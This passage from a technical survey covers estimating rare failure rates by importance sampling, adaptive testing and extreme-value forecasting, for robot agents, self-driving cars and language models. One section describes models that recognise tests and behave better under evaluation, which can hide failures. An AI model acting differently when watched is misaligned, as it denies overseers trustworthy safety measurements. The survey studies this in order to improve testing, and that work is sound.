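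A simpler method, which replays the starting conditions that caused failures in training, took a median of 10,000 humanoid runs to find a first failure. For one of the agents, none of those conditions still caused a fall, so the researchers had to go back to random testing.

The predictor's highest-ranked poses were the most dangerous. The median search took 33 runs when the researchers chose the worst of 10,000 poses each time, 11 when they chose from 100,000, and 173 when they chose from only 1,000.

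The gain was much smaller for estimation than for search, 14-fold in driving and 34-fold for the humanoid, because the estimate also has to include failures from conditions that the predictor rates as fairly safe. Uesato and colleagues take the accuracy of their estimates as evidence that the proposal reached all the important failures, though this argument may not hold in general.

The predictor also helped choose among the 50 versions of the humanoid agent, 36 of which random testing could not rank. The predictor-guided test quickly produced failures in the weaker versions, and the version it picked was more than three times as reliable as random testing's choice. Taking the last version would not have worked well, because reliability went up and down during training.

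The experiments compare the predictor only with random testing and replay. Uesato and colleagues left out the cross-entropy method and splitting because their failure signal was yes or no. But the humanoid simulator tracks head height, so the lowest height in a run could have served as a safety score. It is therefore unclear how much of the gain a tester could have achieved without a predictor.

### When the final agent fails in a new way

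The continuation approach assumes that weaker agents fail in ways related to the final agent's failures. Uesato and colleagues say the approach is insufficient if the failure modes look nothing alike.

Suppose 1 run in 100 starts the humanoid in a leaning pose, and early versions of the agent often fall from it. Later training teaches the agent a quick recovery step that eliminates these falls. But the step makes the agent fall 1% of the time when it starts in a crouch, which happens in 1 run in 1,000. The final agent's failure rate is therefore 1 in 100,000, and all of its falls start from a crouch.

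The predictor was trained on many falls from leaning poses and almost none from crouched ones. If it gives leaning poses a failure probability of 0.5 and everything else 1 in a million, the search will choose a leaning pose every time and never find a fall. The estimator starts only about 1 in 8,000 of its runs from a crouch, so 15,000 runs have a 2% chance of producing any fall, and the estimate is almost always zero. If one fall does occur, its weight of 8 makes the estimate 54 times too high. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which estimates rare outputs of language models, calls this problem under-coverage.

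Uesato and colleagues describe three safeguards. The first is that a predictor trained on weaker agents usually overestimates failure probabilities, which makes it less likely to dismiss a dangerous condition. But overestimating every probability by the same factor doesn't change the proposal distribution. This safeguard therefore helps only if the weaker agents fail under more conditions as well as more often, which they don't in the example.

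The second safeguard is for starting conditions that the predictor hasn't seen before. The humanoid predictor compares each pose with the 32 most similar ones in its training data and computes

$$\hat h(x) = \frac{b + \sum_{\text{failed}} w_i}{2b + \sum_{\text{all}} w_i},$$

where $w_i$ shrinks as pose $i$ gets less similar to $x$, and $b$ is a small learned number called a pseudo-count. For a pose unlike any in the data, all the $w_i$ are near zero and the prediction is close to one half, so the estimator will often run it. In the example, though, about 200 of the last 200,000 training episodes start from a crouch. Even if the final agent had run all 200, only about two would have ended in a fall. The predictor would treat crouched poses as familiar and safe. A pseudo-count protects against unfamiliar conditions, but not against new behaviour in familiar ones.

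The third safeguard is to run direct Monte Carlo alongside the predictor. If the direct runs produce several failures, the tester uses the direct estimate. Otherwise, the tester uses the predictor's estimate. This takes at most twice as many runs as direct testing alone. In the example, 15,000 direct runs have only a 14% chance of including even one fall, so the tester would still report the predictor's estimate of zero. The direct runs do give an upper bound of 2 in 10,000, which is correct but 20 times the actual rate.

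A tester could also set a minimum for the predictions. With a minimum of 1 in 100, crouched poses would come up about as often as in real use. But about 93% of the runs would go to conditions other than leaning ones, so the test would be little faster than direct Monte Carlo.

### Learning from very few failures

A tester who doesn't trust weaker agents can try to learn from the few failures the system itself produces. In *Predictive Risk for Efficient Black-Box Validation of Autonomous Vehicles*, a Stanford student project, Moss (2021) ran 1,000 episodes of adaptive stress testing on a simulated car approaching a stopped vehicle. He then fitted a simple classifier to each run's final distance and closing speed, and added its output to the opponent's reward. In a setting where ordinary stress testing caused collisions in 0.4% of runs, the new reward raised the rate to 11–15%, although the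 classifier had learned from only three collisions. In a setting where the rate was already 14%, it rose to 44–64%.

The classifier's input includes how the run ended, so it can be used to reward the opponent for getting close to a collision but not to choose starting conditions in advance.

Dawson, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rare event modeling with self-regularized normalizing flows*, train a normalizing flow on a handful of failures. The method tries to keep the flow close enough to normal operation that it doesn't copy accidental details of those failures, but not so close that it misses what made them failures. They applied it to Southwest Airlines' 2022 scheduling crisis. The method is useful for understanding a failure that has already happened, but a model of what failures look like doesn't by itself give their frequency.

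### Test traffic that learns when to interfere

Uesato and colleagues' predictor uses only information from the start of a run. In traffic, danger can arise at any moment, and a proposal distribution that changes every driver's behaviour all the time produces unusable importance weights. Feng, Sun and colleagues trained a network to select when another vehicle should do something dangerous (*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Nature, 2023).

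Their ordinary traffic follows probability distributions of driver behaviour fitted to recorded driving in Michigan. Every tenth of a second, each vehicle draws one of 33 manoeuvres, which are 31 levels of acceleration and a lane change to either side. A formula called the criticality measure roughly estimates the chance of a crash within about a second, and it is used to pick the most dangerous vehicle and that vehicle's most dangerous manoeuvre. The network outputs the probability that the vehicle makes that manoeuvre. The other vehicles still follow the fitted distributions, so they don't affect the importance weight.

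Ordinary reinforcement learning failed to train such networks because nearly all moments in traffic are irrelevant to crashes, and their random variation hides the signal from the few that matter. Feng and colleagues developed dense reinforcement learning, which deletes the irrelevant moments from the training data and joins the rest. On a 400-metre stretch of two-lane highway, this removed 99.8% of the time steps. They prove that if the deleted moments are irrelevant, deleting them leaves the average training signal unchanged and never increases its variance.

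The network's reward is zero if a run ends without a crash. If the run ends in a crash, the reward is

$$r = -\,\frac{p_0(x)}{q_\pi(x)}\cdot\frac{p_0(x)}{q_b(x)},$$

where $q_\pi$ is the proposal that the network is learning and $q_b$ is the distribution that produces the training runs. The average reward equals minus the average squared weight of the failures under $q_\pi$. So the network earns the highest reward when the crash-rate estimate has the smallest variance.

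Keeping $q_b$ separate from the proposal matters because, if the proposal generates its own training runs, a type of crash that it stops producing no longer lowers its reward. Feng and colleagues found that a network trained this way underestimated the crash rate, even though it caused more and more crashes during training. They solved this by generating all the training runs from a fixed distribution in which the dangerous manoeuvre has a 1% chance.

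The table gives the number of tests needed to estimate the crash rate within 30% at 90% confidence.

| Test | Ordinary traffic | Trained traffic |
|---|---|---|
| 400 m, two-lane highway | 190 million | 91,000 |
| 25 km, three-lane highway | 1.7 million | 1,800 |
| Roundabout in Germany | 8.9 million | 3,760 |
| Real car on a highway test track | 25 million | 156 |
| Real car on the Mcity urban test track | 21 million | 117 |

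On the two-lane highway, the researchers checked the result against 234 million ordinary runs and found the same crash rate, about 1.6 per 10 million runs, within the precision of the tests. The figures for trained traffic leave out the computation used for training, which ran on 500 processor cores. But the trained traffic worked on a second driving program without retraining, so testers can spread that computation over several systems.

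The last two rows come from a real Lincoln car running Autoware, an open-source driving system, among simulated vehicles. These results look the most impressive but are the least informative about real roads. The university team couldn't drive 10,000 laps, so it replaced its traffic model with a simpler one. The car also received the other vehicles' positions by radio, so the test didn't include errors in the car's own perception.

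Later work from 2025 and 2026 also changes one vehicle's behaviour, as *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes, but puts more effort into modelling the ordinary traffic. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) points out that recorded driving contains too few dangerous events for a fitted model to reproduce real crash frequencies. It therefore gives simulated drivers a probability of making human errors, and uses crash-causation studies to relate those errors to types of crash. This assumes that the crashes from an error rise in proportion to how often drivers make it. That is reasonable when one mistake is enough to cause a crash, but if a crash needs two drivers to make the same mistake at once, doubling the error probability would quadruple the crashes.

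*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) reports that Autoware crashed about 3 times per 1,000 miles in this kind of test at Mcity, about 1,000 times the rate of an average human driver. The 21 million ordinary tests in the 2023 paper imply only about 1.4 crashes per million tests on the same track. The software and routes may have changed between the two papers, but the gap is so large that the traffic model is probably a major cause.

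### Predicting failures from recorded drives

Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, needs to find failures in each new version of its planner and estimate how common they are. *Rate-Informed Discovery via Bayesian Adaptive Multifidelity Sampling* (Sinha, Nikdel and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that does both. It learns from simulations of the current planner, so it doesn't need to assume that earlier versions fail in similar ways.

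The operating distribution is a collection of 44,911 short segments of recorded driving. A neural network converts the scene at the start of each segment into 12 numbers, so that similar scenes have similar numbers. To calculate a segment's safety score, the researchers simulate it 32 times, record the shortest time to collision in each simulation, and take the 25th percentile of those 32 values. They set the failure threshold at 0.43 seconds, so 1% of the segments, about 449, count as failures.

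A Gaussian process predicts the score of each segment from its 12 numbers, along with the uncertainty of the prediction. Together these give $\hat h(x)$, the probability that the segment scores below the threshold. The method works as follows:

1. Simulate a small random batch of segments and fit the Gaussian process to their scores.
2. For each segment, compute $\hat h(1-\hat h)$, which is highest when the model cannot tell whether the segment fails.
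3. Choose the next segments to simulate so that the average of this quantity over all segments should fall as much as possible for the computing cost. A cheap version of the simulation, with 5 runs instead of 32, is also available.
4. Refit the model, repeat steps 2 and 3, and then draw a large final sample with probability proportional to $\hat h^{2.5}$. Importance weights correct the count.

Step 3 favours segments that resemble many others and differ from those already simulated, because learning about them reduces the total uncertainty the most. This helps find new, common failure modes. *An adaptive multi-fidelity sampling framework for safety analysis* (2022) used a similar method for connected cars. Its low-fidelity simulations spread over the whole space, while the high-fidelity ones clustered along the boundary between accident and no accident, where precision affects the estimated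 rate.

Sinha and colleagues used the equivalent of 50 full segment simulations for learning and about 2,250 for the final sample. The table shows relative errors calculated from their reported variances.

| Method | Share of the failing segments found | Relative error of the rate |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 51% | 9% |
| Full method without cheap simulations | 39% | 10% |
| Gaussian process with randomly chosen simulations | 37% | 24% |
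| Cross-entropy | 10% | 21% |
| Difficulty model from other planner versions | 5% | 23% |
| Direct Monte Carlo | 5% | 37% |

The method found ten times as many failures as direct Monte Carlo, and its variance was about 16 times lower. The variance comparison is too generous to the method, because a direct test of 2,250 segments with a 1% failure rate should have a relative error of about 21%, not 37%. The baseline seems to have sampled segments according to random scores instead of with equal probability, which adds variance. Compared with a direct test that samples with equal probability, the method's variance is about five times lower, and cross-entropy is no more precise than direct testing.

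If the predicted probabilities were accurate, the square-root rule would apply here too, with $\hat h$ standing for the model's uncertainty about each segment. The best exponent was much larger, at 2.5, which suggests that the Gaussian process gave many safe segments too high a failure probability. This is understandable after only 50 simulations. The researchers picked the exponent by trying several on the same data, where they already knew every segment's score, and a tester with a new planner wouldn't have those scores.

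A 1% failure rate is also far from rare. With 44,911 segments, the smallest nonzero estimate the method can produce is about 1 in 45,000, and a planner that fails on one segment in 100,000 would probably fail on none of them. Unlike Uesato and colleagues' predictor, the method also requires a graded score.

The difficulty model is the closest in this experiment to the continuation approach, because it learned from simulations of other versions of the planner. It found 5% of the failures, no more than random sampling would, and its relative error was slightly worse than that of a proper direct test. This is a reason for caution about relying on other versions of a system, but the experiment didn't directly test Uesato and colleagues' method. The model predicted a segment's general difficulty, not specifically a low time to collision, and the planner being tested may have differed more from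 the earlier versions than a finished agent differs from its own late-training versions.

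## Failure-rate estimates for language models

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the program that runs it usually draws one at random. The same prompt can therefore lead to a harmless answer on one run and a harmful one on the next. Users add a second source of randomness, because they decide which prompts the model receives. If $c$ is a prompt drawn from the operating distribution $P_0$, and $r(c)$ is the probability that the answer to $c$ fails, the failure rate is

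$$p = \mathbb{E}_{c\sim P_0}\big[r(c)\big].$$

Many tests collect only one or a few answers per prompt, so they miss small values of $r(c)$. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured how much such tests miss in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They gave five models 313 requests that a safe model should refuse, and used a classifier to decide which answers were harmful. They compared the single answer produced by choosing the most likely token at each step with 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each request.

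| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one answer each | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The last column is very sensitive to the classifier's false alarms. If the classifier wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 50,000, those errors alone would produce Olmo's 17.9%.

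Angell and colleagues also had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, keeping the meaning, and the estimated failure rates often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Phi-4, the estimate was 9 in 10 million for the original and 19% for the worst rewording. If users chose among those 26 wordings at random, the worst one alone would put the request's failure rate above 0.7%.

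### A copy of the model that fails more often

Importance sampling suits language models because anyone with access to the model can calculate the exact probability of any answer. A tester can draw answers from an altered copy of the model and give each one an importance weight. This weight is the product of one ratio per token, which is the token's probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy. Long answers multiply many ratios, so they cause the same problem as long simulator runs.

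Angell and colleagues made their copies by activation steering. They took the difference between the model's average internal activations on safe examples and on unsafe ones, and added a multiple of it to the activations while the copy generated text. To keep the importance weights under control, they mixed the copy's token probabilities with the original's and switched back to the original model after the first few tokens, so every later token contributes a factor of exactly 1. They used the cross-entropy method on a tenth of the requests to choose the steering strength, the mixing share and the switching point, then used the same settings for all the requests.

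The paper reports matching direct Monte Carlo with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, for example estimating rates of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers. The check on the rarest rates is weak because each reference value came from 10,000 direct answers. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, that many answers contain one failure on average and none 37% of the time. The comparison also left out requests whose reference was zero. The evidence is better near 1 in 1,000, where a reference contains about ten failures. For one request to Phi-4, the paper gives a rate of 5 in a trillion, which no direct test could confirm. The rate may be that low, or the steered copy may not produce the harmful answers that Phi-4 would give.

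### Searching without a safety score

Steering requires examples of the failure, which a tester may not have. Subset simulation and the usual form of the cross-entropy method require a safety score that measures how close a run is to failure. For a car, time to collision can be that score, but language models have no natural equivalent, since an agent either has or hasn't deleted important data.

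*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* considers the obvious score, the probability that the text so far will end in failure. Computing it exactly requires summing over every possible continuation. GPT-2 Small, with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, has about $10^{47}$ possible ten-token outputs. Before the first token, this score equals the failure rate, so a tester who could compute it would already have the estimate.

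The Columbia University method therefore keeps a yes-or-no rule for failure and guides the search with a separate signal, which only has to rise as failure becomes more likely. If the failure is an agent gaining permissions it shouldn't have and then deleting a database, the signal could be the probability that it issues a delete command. Many of these commands would be blocked for lack of permission, which wastes some samples but does little other harm. A signal that ignores one route to failure is worse, because the copy may then almost never take that route.

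The copy starts out identical to the original, and the method trains a small set of additional weights:

1. Draw 128 outputs from the current copy.
2. For each output, compute the signal and a penalty. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the copy's and the original's next-token probabilities, added up over the output.
3. Adjust the copy to increase the signal minus $\lambda$ times the penalty.
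4. If a few outputs carry most of the importance weight, raise $\lambda$. Otherwise lower it.
5. After 300 rounds, freeze the copy, draw fresh outputs from it, and compute the importance-sampling estimate.

To check the estimates, the Columbia researchers needed rare events with known probabilities. They chose events such as "this token appears somewhere in the output", because the reference then doesn't depend on seeing the event. For a token $v$, each ordinary output contributes

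$$\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} p(v\mid y_{<\ell})\,\mathbf{1}\{v\notin y_{<\ell}\},$$

where $L$ is the number of tokens in the output and $p(v\mid y_{<\ell})$ is the original model's probability of $v$ given the text before position $\ell$. This is the sum of the chances that $v$ would appear for the first time at each position. The average of this sum is the exact probability, and every output contributes to it even if $v$ never appears. For the rarest events the relative error of the reference was about 1%.

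The table gives the number of outputs each method needed for 95% of its estimates to fall within a factor of ten of the true rate. For direct Monte Carlo this is about $3/p$, as in the rule of three. The counts in the last column include training the copy. The single-token rows are averages over ten events.

| Event | Probability | Direct outputs | Outputs from the copy | Saving in computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
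| One token in 10, GPT-2 Small | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 87 million | 349 | 1,750× |
| One token in 50, GPT-2 Small | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 92 million | 1,103 | 949× |
| One token in 10, Gemma-2 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 135 million | 1,445 | – |
| Three tokens in a set order, GPT-2 Small | 1.3 in a million | 2.4 million | 1,152 | 35× |
| Three tokens in any order, GPT-2 Small | 3.7 in a million | 805,000 | 4,096 | 11× |
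| Three tokens in a set order, GPT-2 Small | 1 in 10,000 | 29,000 | 256 | 0.4× |

In the last row, direct Monte Carlo takes less compute, because training the copy takes more than generating the 29,000 direct outputs it replaces. The saving also shrinks when a failure can happen in more ways. For example, if a failure is three tokens in any order, there are six possible orders, and the copy has to produce them in about the same proportions as the original.

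Across 319 events, some as rare as 1 in a billion, the method generally needed far fewer outputs than direct sampling to estimate probabilities to within a factor of ten, which is a loose standard. With only 128 outputs per estimate, the 95th-percentile error for GPT-2's rarest events was about a factor of 15. The cross-entropy variants tested gave no measurable gain on 50-token outputs.

The models are small, with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters, and the outputs are short. The search signal was also unusually good because the researchers guided the copy with the target token's own probability. Nobody has a verified one-in-a-billion rate for a realistic agent failure to test the method against. According to the paper, the observed weights can also look fine while the copy misses part of the failure region.

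### Random prompts

The methods above hold the prompt fixed. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) instead varies the prompt and always takes the model's most likely next token. It estimates how often a random prompt would make that token a particular rare one. Two of its methods use importance sampling to search for prompts that produce the rare token. Two others fit simple distributions to the model's internal activations on ordinary prompts and extrapolate from those.

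The two importance-sampling methods had lower error than the activation methods. Averaged over eight kinds of prompt, their errors were 2.2 and 3.3 on one small model and 3.2 each on another. The better activation method had errors of 3.8 and 4.9 on the two models, and guessing the same constant for every token gave 6.5 and 6.9. Neither importance-sampling method had the lowest error on every kind of prompt.

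*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that for the rarest tokens, a search over prompts often finds none that produce the token, so the estimate falls to zero. The search also requires the exact probability of every prompt, which nobody knows for real users. The activation methods, by contrast, mostly overestimate the probability of rare events, because they treat parts of the activations as independent although a few extreme values dominate them.

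### An assumed share of hostile users

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *SCARCE*, estimate a failure rate for a whole population of users by assuming that a share $\eta$ of them is trying to get harmful answers:

$$p \approx \eta\cdot P(\text{failure}\mid\text{hostile user}).$$

Wang and colleagues assume that users who aren't hostile cause practically no failures. They had a language model play a hostile user in 20-turn conversations with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A safety classifier, Llama-Guard-3-8B, estimated the probability that each answer was unsafe, and Wang and colleagues counted anything above 0.80 as a failure. The 2,016 conversations, about half of which had harmless aims, produced 40,320 answers.

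Their main idea is to take the missing safety score from the classifier's internal activations:

1. Average the classifier's last layer over each answer, which gives 4,096 numbers, and compress these to 64.
2. Find the direction in which the compressed activations vary most, and use an answer's position along it as the score.
3. Run subset simulation on this score to estimate the probability of a region $A$ close to failure. The best version set the edge of $A$ at the 75th percentile of the scores of known failures.
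4. Correct for the difference between $A$ and actual failures:

$$P(\text{failure}) = P(A)\cdot\frac{P(\text{failure}\mid A)}{P(A\mid\text{failure})}.$$

Suppose 1 answer in 10,000 lies in $A$, 90% of the answers in $A$ are failures, and $A$ contains a quarter of all failures. The failure rate is then $0.0001\times0.9/0.25$, or 3.6 in 10,000.

For values of $\eta$ from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10, the estimates differed from the reference rates by 2.6% on average. The reference rates were themselves uncertain by about 28%, so this does not show that the estimates were within 2.6% of the true rates. If the correction in step 4 came from the same labelled answers as the reference, the close agreement is partly automatic, because the formula then returns the reference rate whenever $P(A)$ is right. When the researchers applied the old correction to a second style of attack, the error was about 42%.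 Refitting the correction on labelled answers from the new attack reduced the error to 2.9%, but a tester facing an unfamiliar attack won't have those labels.

Failures were also not rare among hostile users, who succeeded in 5% to 25% of cases. At a success rate of 10%, about 900 independent direct attempts give a relative error of 10%, and the tester can then multiply the result by $\eta$, the assumed share of hostile users. The final rate is small because $\eta$ is small, and halving $\eta$ halves the estimate. If $\eta$ is 1 in 1,000 and hostile users succeed 10% of the time, they contribute 1 failure in 10,000. A failure rate of 1 in 10,000 among ordinary users would roughly double the total. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their scaling is not a model of how real users behave.

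They also prove that if each stage's estimate is not too high on average, then with 95% probability the overall estimate never exceeds 20 times the true probability, wherever the procedure stops. The bound doesn't limit how far the estimate can fall below the true probability, which is the more worrying error for a developer deciding whether to release a model.

### Forecasting from a small test to deployment

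A good estimate of $r(c)$ for 1,000 prompts isn't enough to predict what will happen when users send millions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), from Anthropic, addresses this problem with extreme-value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. For many distributions, the extreme tail approaches one of three standard shapes, so a tester can fit the shape to the largest observed values and extend it beyond them.

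They convert each prompt's failure probability to a score, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln r)$, and assume that the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls along a straight line. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test. If $Q(n)$ is the failure probability that one prompt in $n$ exceeds, the straight line implies

$$-\ln Q(n) = C\,n^{-k},$$

with constants $C$ and $k$ from the fit.

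For example, suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts the tenth-worst has a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 and the worst 1 in 1,000. Then $-\ln Q$ falls by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9, when $n$ rises from 100 to 1,000. If it falls by another quarter with each further factor of ten, the worst of 100,000 prompts should fail about 2% of the time. The forecast depends heavily on a few prompts. If the worst prompt in the test had failed 2 times in 1,000, the forecast would be 6%.

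Jones and colleagues checked such forecasts against much larger sets of prompts, up to 1,000 times the size of the test. In the first three rows below, the unwanted behaviour is giving information about dangerous substances. In the last two, it is choosing a misaligned option, such as seeking power, in multiple-choice questions. Each "prompt" in those two rows is a set of instructions that a developer might give the model. The comparison method fits a normal distribution to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ones. Errors are in powers of ten, so an error of 1 is a factor of ten.

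| Forecast | Extreme-value method | Normal distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Failure probability of the worst prompt | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts above a high failure probability, from a test of 1,000 | 0.76 | 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one failure, from a test of 1,000 | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Probability of a misaligned choice under the worst instructions | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Share of instructions that make the misaligned choice the likelier one | 1.05 | 4.10 |

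For the worst prompt, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. That share was 86% in tests that forecast from 900 samples to 90,000. If the average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the other 28% were off by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. The method underestimated the worst prompt's risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the normal distribution, so its errors are less dangerous for a safety decision.

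Most of the tests on dangerous substances measured the probability of one fixed sentence, or of a keyword within it, because a model can compute that without generating thousands of answers. A smaller experiment sampled 100 to 500 answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 prompts. The forecast of the worst prompt's failure rate was off by 0.17 on average, and it correctly predicted whether that rate would exceed 50% in 75% of cases.

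Angell and colleagues made a similar forecast from their reworded requests, using 30% of them to predict the highest failure probability among the other 70%. They report accurate predictions, but they appear to have split the rewordings at random. If so, almost every request in the 70% had another version of itself in the 30%.

Both forecasts assume that test prompts and real prompts come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues suggest building tests from past use or a small trial release, but point out that hostile users adapt to the model and that people find new uses for it. Deployment can also be far larger than any scale they checked, since models receive billions of queries a day.

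### Models that recognise tests

Even if the prompts match, the estimate assumes that the model behaves the same way in a test as in use. A language model can sometimes tell the two apart because artificial scenarios often contain clues. In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* that awareness of being evaluated rose from 2% to 20.6% during one experimental training run.

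Let $a$ be the share of test runs in which the model recognises the test. The test then measures

$$p_{\text{test}} = a\,p_{\text{aware}} + (1-a)\,p_{\text{unaware}},$$

while the rate in real use should be closer to $p_{\text{unaware}}$. Suppose the model never fails when it recognises a test, and recognition has nothing to do with how it would otherwise have behaved. The measured rate is then 98% of the rate in use when $a$ is 2%, and 79% when $a$ is 20.6%. During training the measured rate would fall by 19% with no improvement in real use.

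An error of 19% would be small compared with the others in this field, but a model is unlikely to recognise tests equally often in every scenario. Scenarios that give an agent an easy chance to do something forbidden probably also look staged. If a model would fail in 1 run in 10,000 and recognises the test in 2% of runs, there are 200 recognised runs for every such failure. Even at 2%, the lower figure, recognition could therefore hide every failure and bring the measured rate close to zero. Recognition can also raise the measured rate if a model treats a test as fiction and does things it wouldn't do to real people.

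Like a judge's false alarms, this error survives importance sampling, which would only narrow the interval around $p_{\text{test}}$.

A tester could discard the runs in which the model mentions a test and compute the failure rate from the rest. The remaining runs would still include those where the model recognised the test without mentioning it, and the discarded runs may include the scenarios in which failure was most likely. Testing on prompts from real use removes many of the clues that reveal a test, but this is harder for agents, whose tests usually need simulated files, tools and people so that a failure does no damage.

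## Missed failure modes and estimates that look precise

Importance sampling can give a wrong estimate even when the operating distribution, the failure predicate and the simulator are all sound. If the proposal distribution covers one failure mode and almost never produces another, the estimate leaves out the second, and the standard error calculated from the same runs does not reflect the omission.

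### A precise estimate of the wrong number

Suppose the system with one standard normal input fails when the input is above 4 or below −3.5. Failures on the high side happen in 3.2 of every 100,000 ordinary runs and failures on the low side in 23, so the total failure rate is about 26 in 100,000. A tester who knows only about the high side uses the proposal from the earlier example, a normal distribution centred at 4 with a standard deviation of 1.

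A draw below −3.5 lies at least 7.5 standard deviations from the centre of that proposal and has a probability of about 3 in 100 trillion. A test of 10,000 runs will produce about 5,000 failures, all on the high side. The estimate is 3.2 in 100,000, about eight times too low, with a reported relative error of 2%. More runs only narrow the interval around this wrong estimate. The tester would need about 22 trillion runs for an even chance of seeing one failure on the low side.

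The estimate is still right on average. A failure just below −3.5 has an importance weight of 3.6 billion, so a 10,000-run test that included one would give an estimated failure rate of at least 360,000, although a rate cannot exceed 1. About one test in 3 billion includes such a failure, and these huge overestimates balance the low estimates from the other tests. The true standard error of a 10,000-run test is about 25, but the standard error calculated from the runs is about 7 in 10 million.

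Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems*, prove a general version. Their system fails above $\gamma$ or below $-k\gamma$, with $k$ between 0 and 3, and the proposal is centred at $\gamma$. As $\gamma$ grows, the true relative error grows exponentially. But unless the number of runs also grows exponentially, the estimate is almost always close to the probability of exceeding $\gamma$ alone, and the relative error calculated from the runs stays small.

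Choi and Glynn (2025) show in *Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations* that when failure depends on the average of many independent inputs, a test with too few runs either finds no failures or estimates the probability of a smaller event. That event is roughly the part of the failure region that the proposal can reach in that many draws. In the example, 10,000 draws cover values from about 0.3 to 7.7, so the test measures how often the input falls between 4 and 7.7.

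### Underestimates in test problems

The same error appears when an algorithm chooses the proposal. Arief and colleagues tested several methods on a problem with two normal inputs and two separate places where failures are most likely. They used 30,000 runs, with failure rates as low as 4 in $10^{24}$.

The cross-entropy method with a single normal distribution found only one of the two failure regions. Its estimates were about 50% too low, even though its reported relative error was mostly under 5%. Adaptive splitting gave estimates that were 30% to 40% too low. Cross-entropy with a mixture of two normal distributions did well, but a tester has to know or guess that two are enough.

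Sometimes no number of normal distributions is enough. In another of their problems, a system with five normal inputs fails whenever the inputs lie too far from the origin in any direction, which happens in roughly 1 in 100 million runs. The most likely failures form a sphere. Cross-entropy with 25, 50 and 75 normal distributions gave estimates that were too low every time, though larger mixtures came closer. With more than 20,000 runs, the reported relative errors were small enough to make the estimates look reliable.

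### When a missed mode is harmless

Four of the seven researchers who did that analysis also argue that the danger is easy to overstate. In *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2021) point out that the usual efficiency criterion penalises a proposal for events that will never happen in a realistic test.

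If the low-side failures began at −5 instead of −3.5, they would make up only 0.9% of all failures. By the variance criterion, the proposal centred at 4 would need more than $10^{17}$ runs for a relative error of 10%. But almost every test of a few hundred runs would have about that error, because none of its runs would land below −5.

Bai and colleagues prove that, under standard conditions, centring the proposal on the single most likely failure is enough to estimate the failure probability as failures become rarer, provided the number of runs stays moderate. This result is useful for systems with many parameters, where finding every failure mode may be infeasible.

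To rely on this result, a tester must have found the most likely failure. In the original example, that failure is at −3.5. A proposal centred there gives an estimate 12% too low, while the one centred at 4 gives an estimate 88% too low, even though the two estimates look equally precise.

The result also describes a limit that real systems may be far from. If the system fails above 4 or below −4.1, the most likely failure is at 4, but a proposal centred there misses 39% of the failure rate. If engineers moved both thresholds outward in proportion, the missing share would fall to 1% only when the failure rate reached about 1 in $10^{41}$. Bai and colleagues offer their criterion as a complement to the variance, for cases where a tester cannot find all the modes, and say that testers still need diagnostics to detect when the criterion's conditions fail.

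### Deep-PrAE: an upper bound in place of an estimate

Arief and colleagues propose a remedy called Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation (Deep-PrAE). Because a tester will not map the failure region exactly, the method learns a region that is certain to contain all the failures. It then estimates the probability of that region, which is an upper bound on the failure rate.

The certainty comes from an assumption called orthogonal monotonicity: if a run fails, every run that is at least as extreme in all its inputs fails too. It follows that if a run is safe, every run that is milder in all its inputs is also safe. Each safe run therefore clears a box that stretches from the origin to its own inputs. The method has these steps:

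1. Collect a first batch of runs with any method that produces failures, such as cross-entropy or splitting, and label each run as failed or safe.
2. Train a neural network to separate the two groups.
3. Tighten the network's cut-off until everything it marks as safe lies inside the boxes. Everything else counts as failure.
4. Find the dominating points of the learned failure region, as described below.
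5. Draw new inputs from an equal mixture of normal distributions centred on the dominating points, and use importance weights to estimate the probability of the learned region.

A dominating point is the likeliest failure within one part of the failure region. For standard normal inputs, a set of such points is complete if every failing input $x$ satisfies

$$a^{\top}(x-a)\ge 0$$

for at least one point $a$ in the set. Geometrically, each point covers whatever lies beyond a flat surface through it, at right angles to the line from the origin. The algorithm finds the likeliest failure, removes everything that point covers, finds the likeliest failure in the remainder, and repeats until nothing is left. The network is built from straight-line pieces, so a standard optimisation program can solve each step.

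In the two-sided example, the dominating points are 4 and −3.5. Sampling from an equal mixture of normal distributions centred on these points takes about 680 runs to reach a relative error of 10%.

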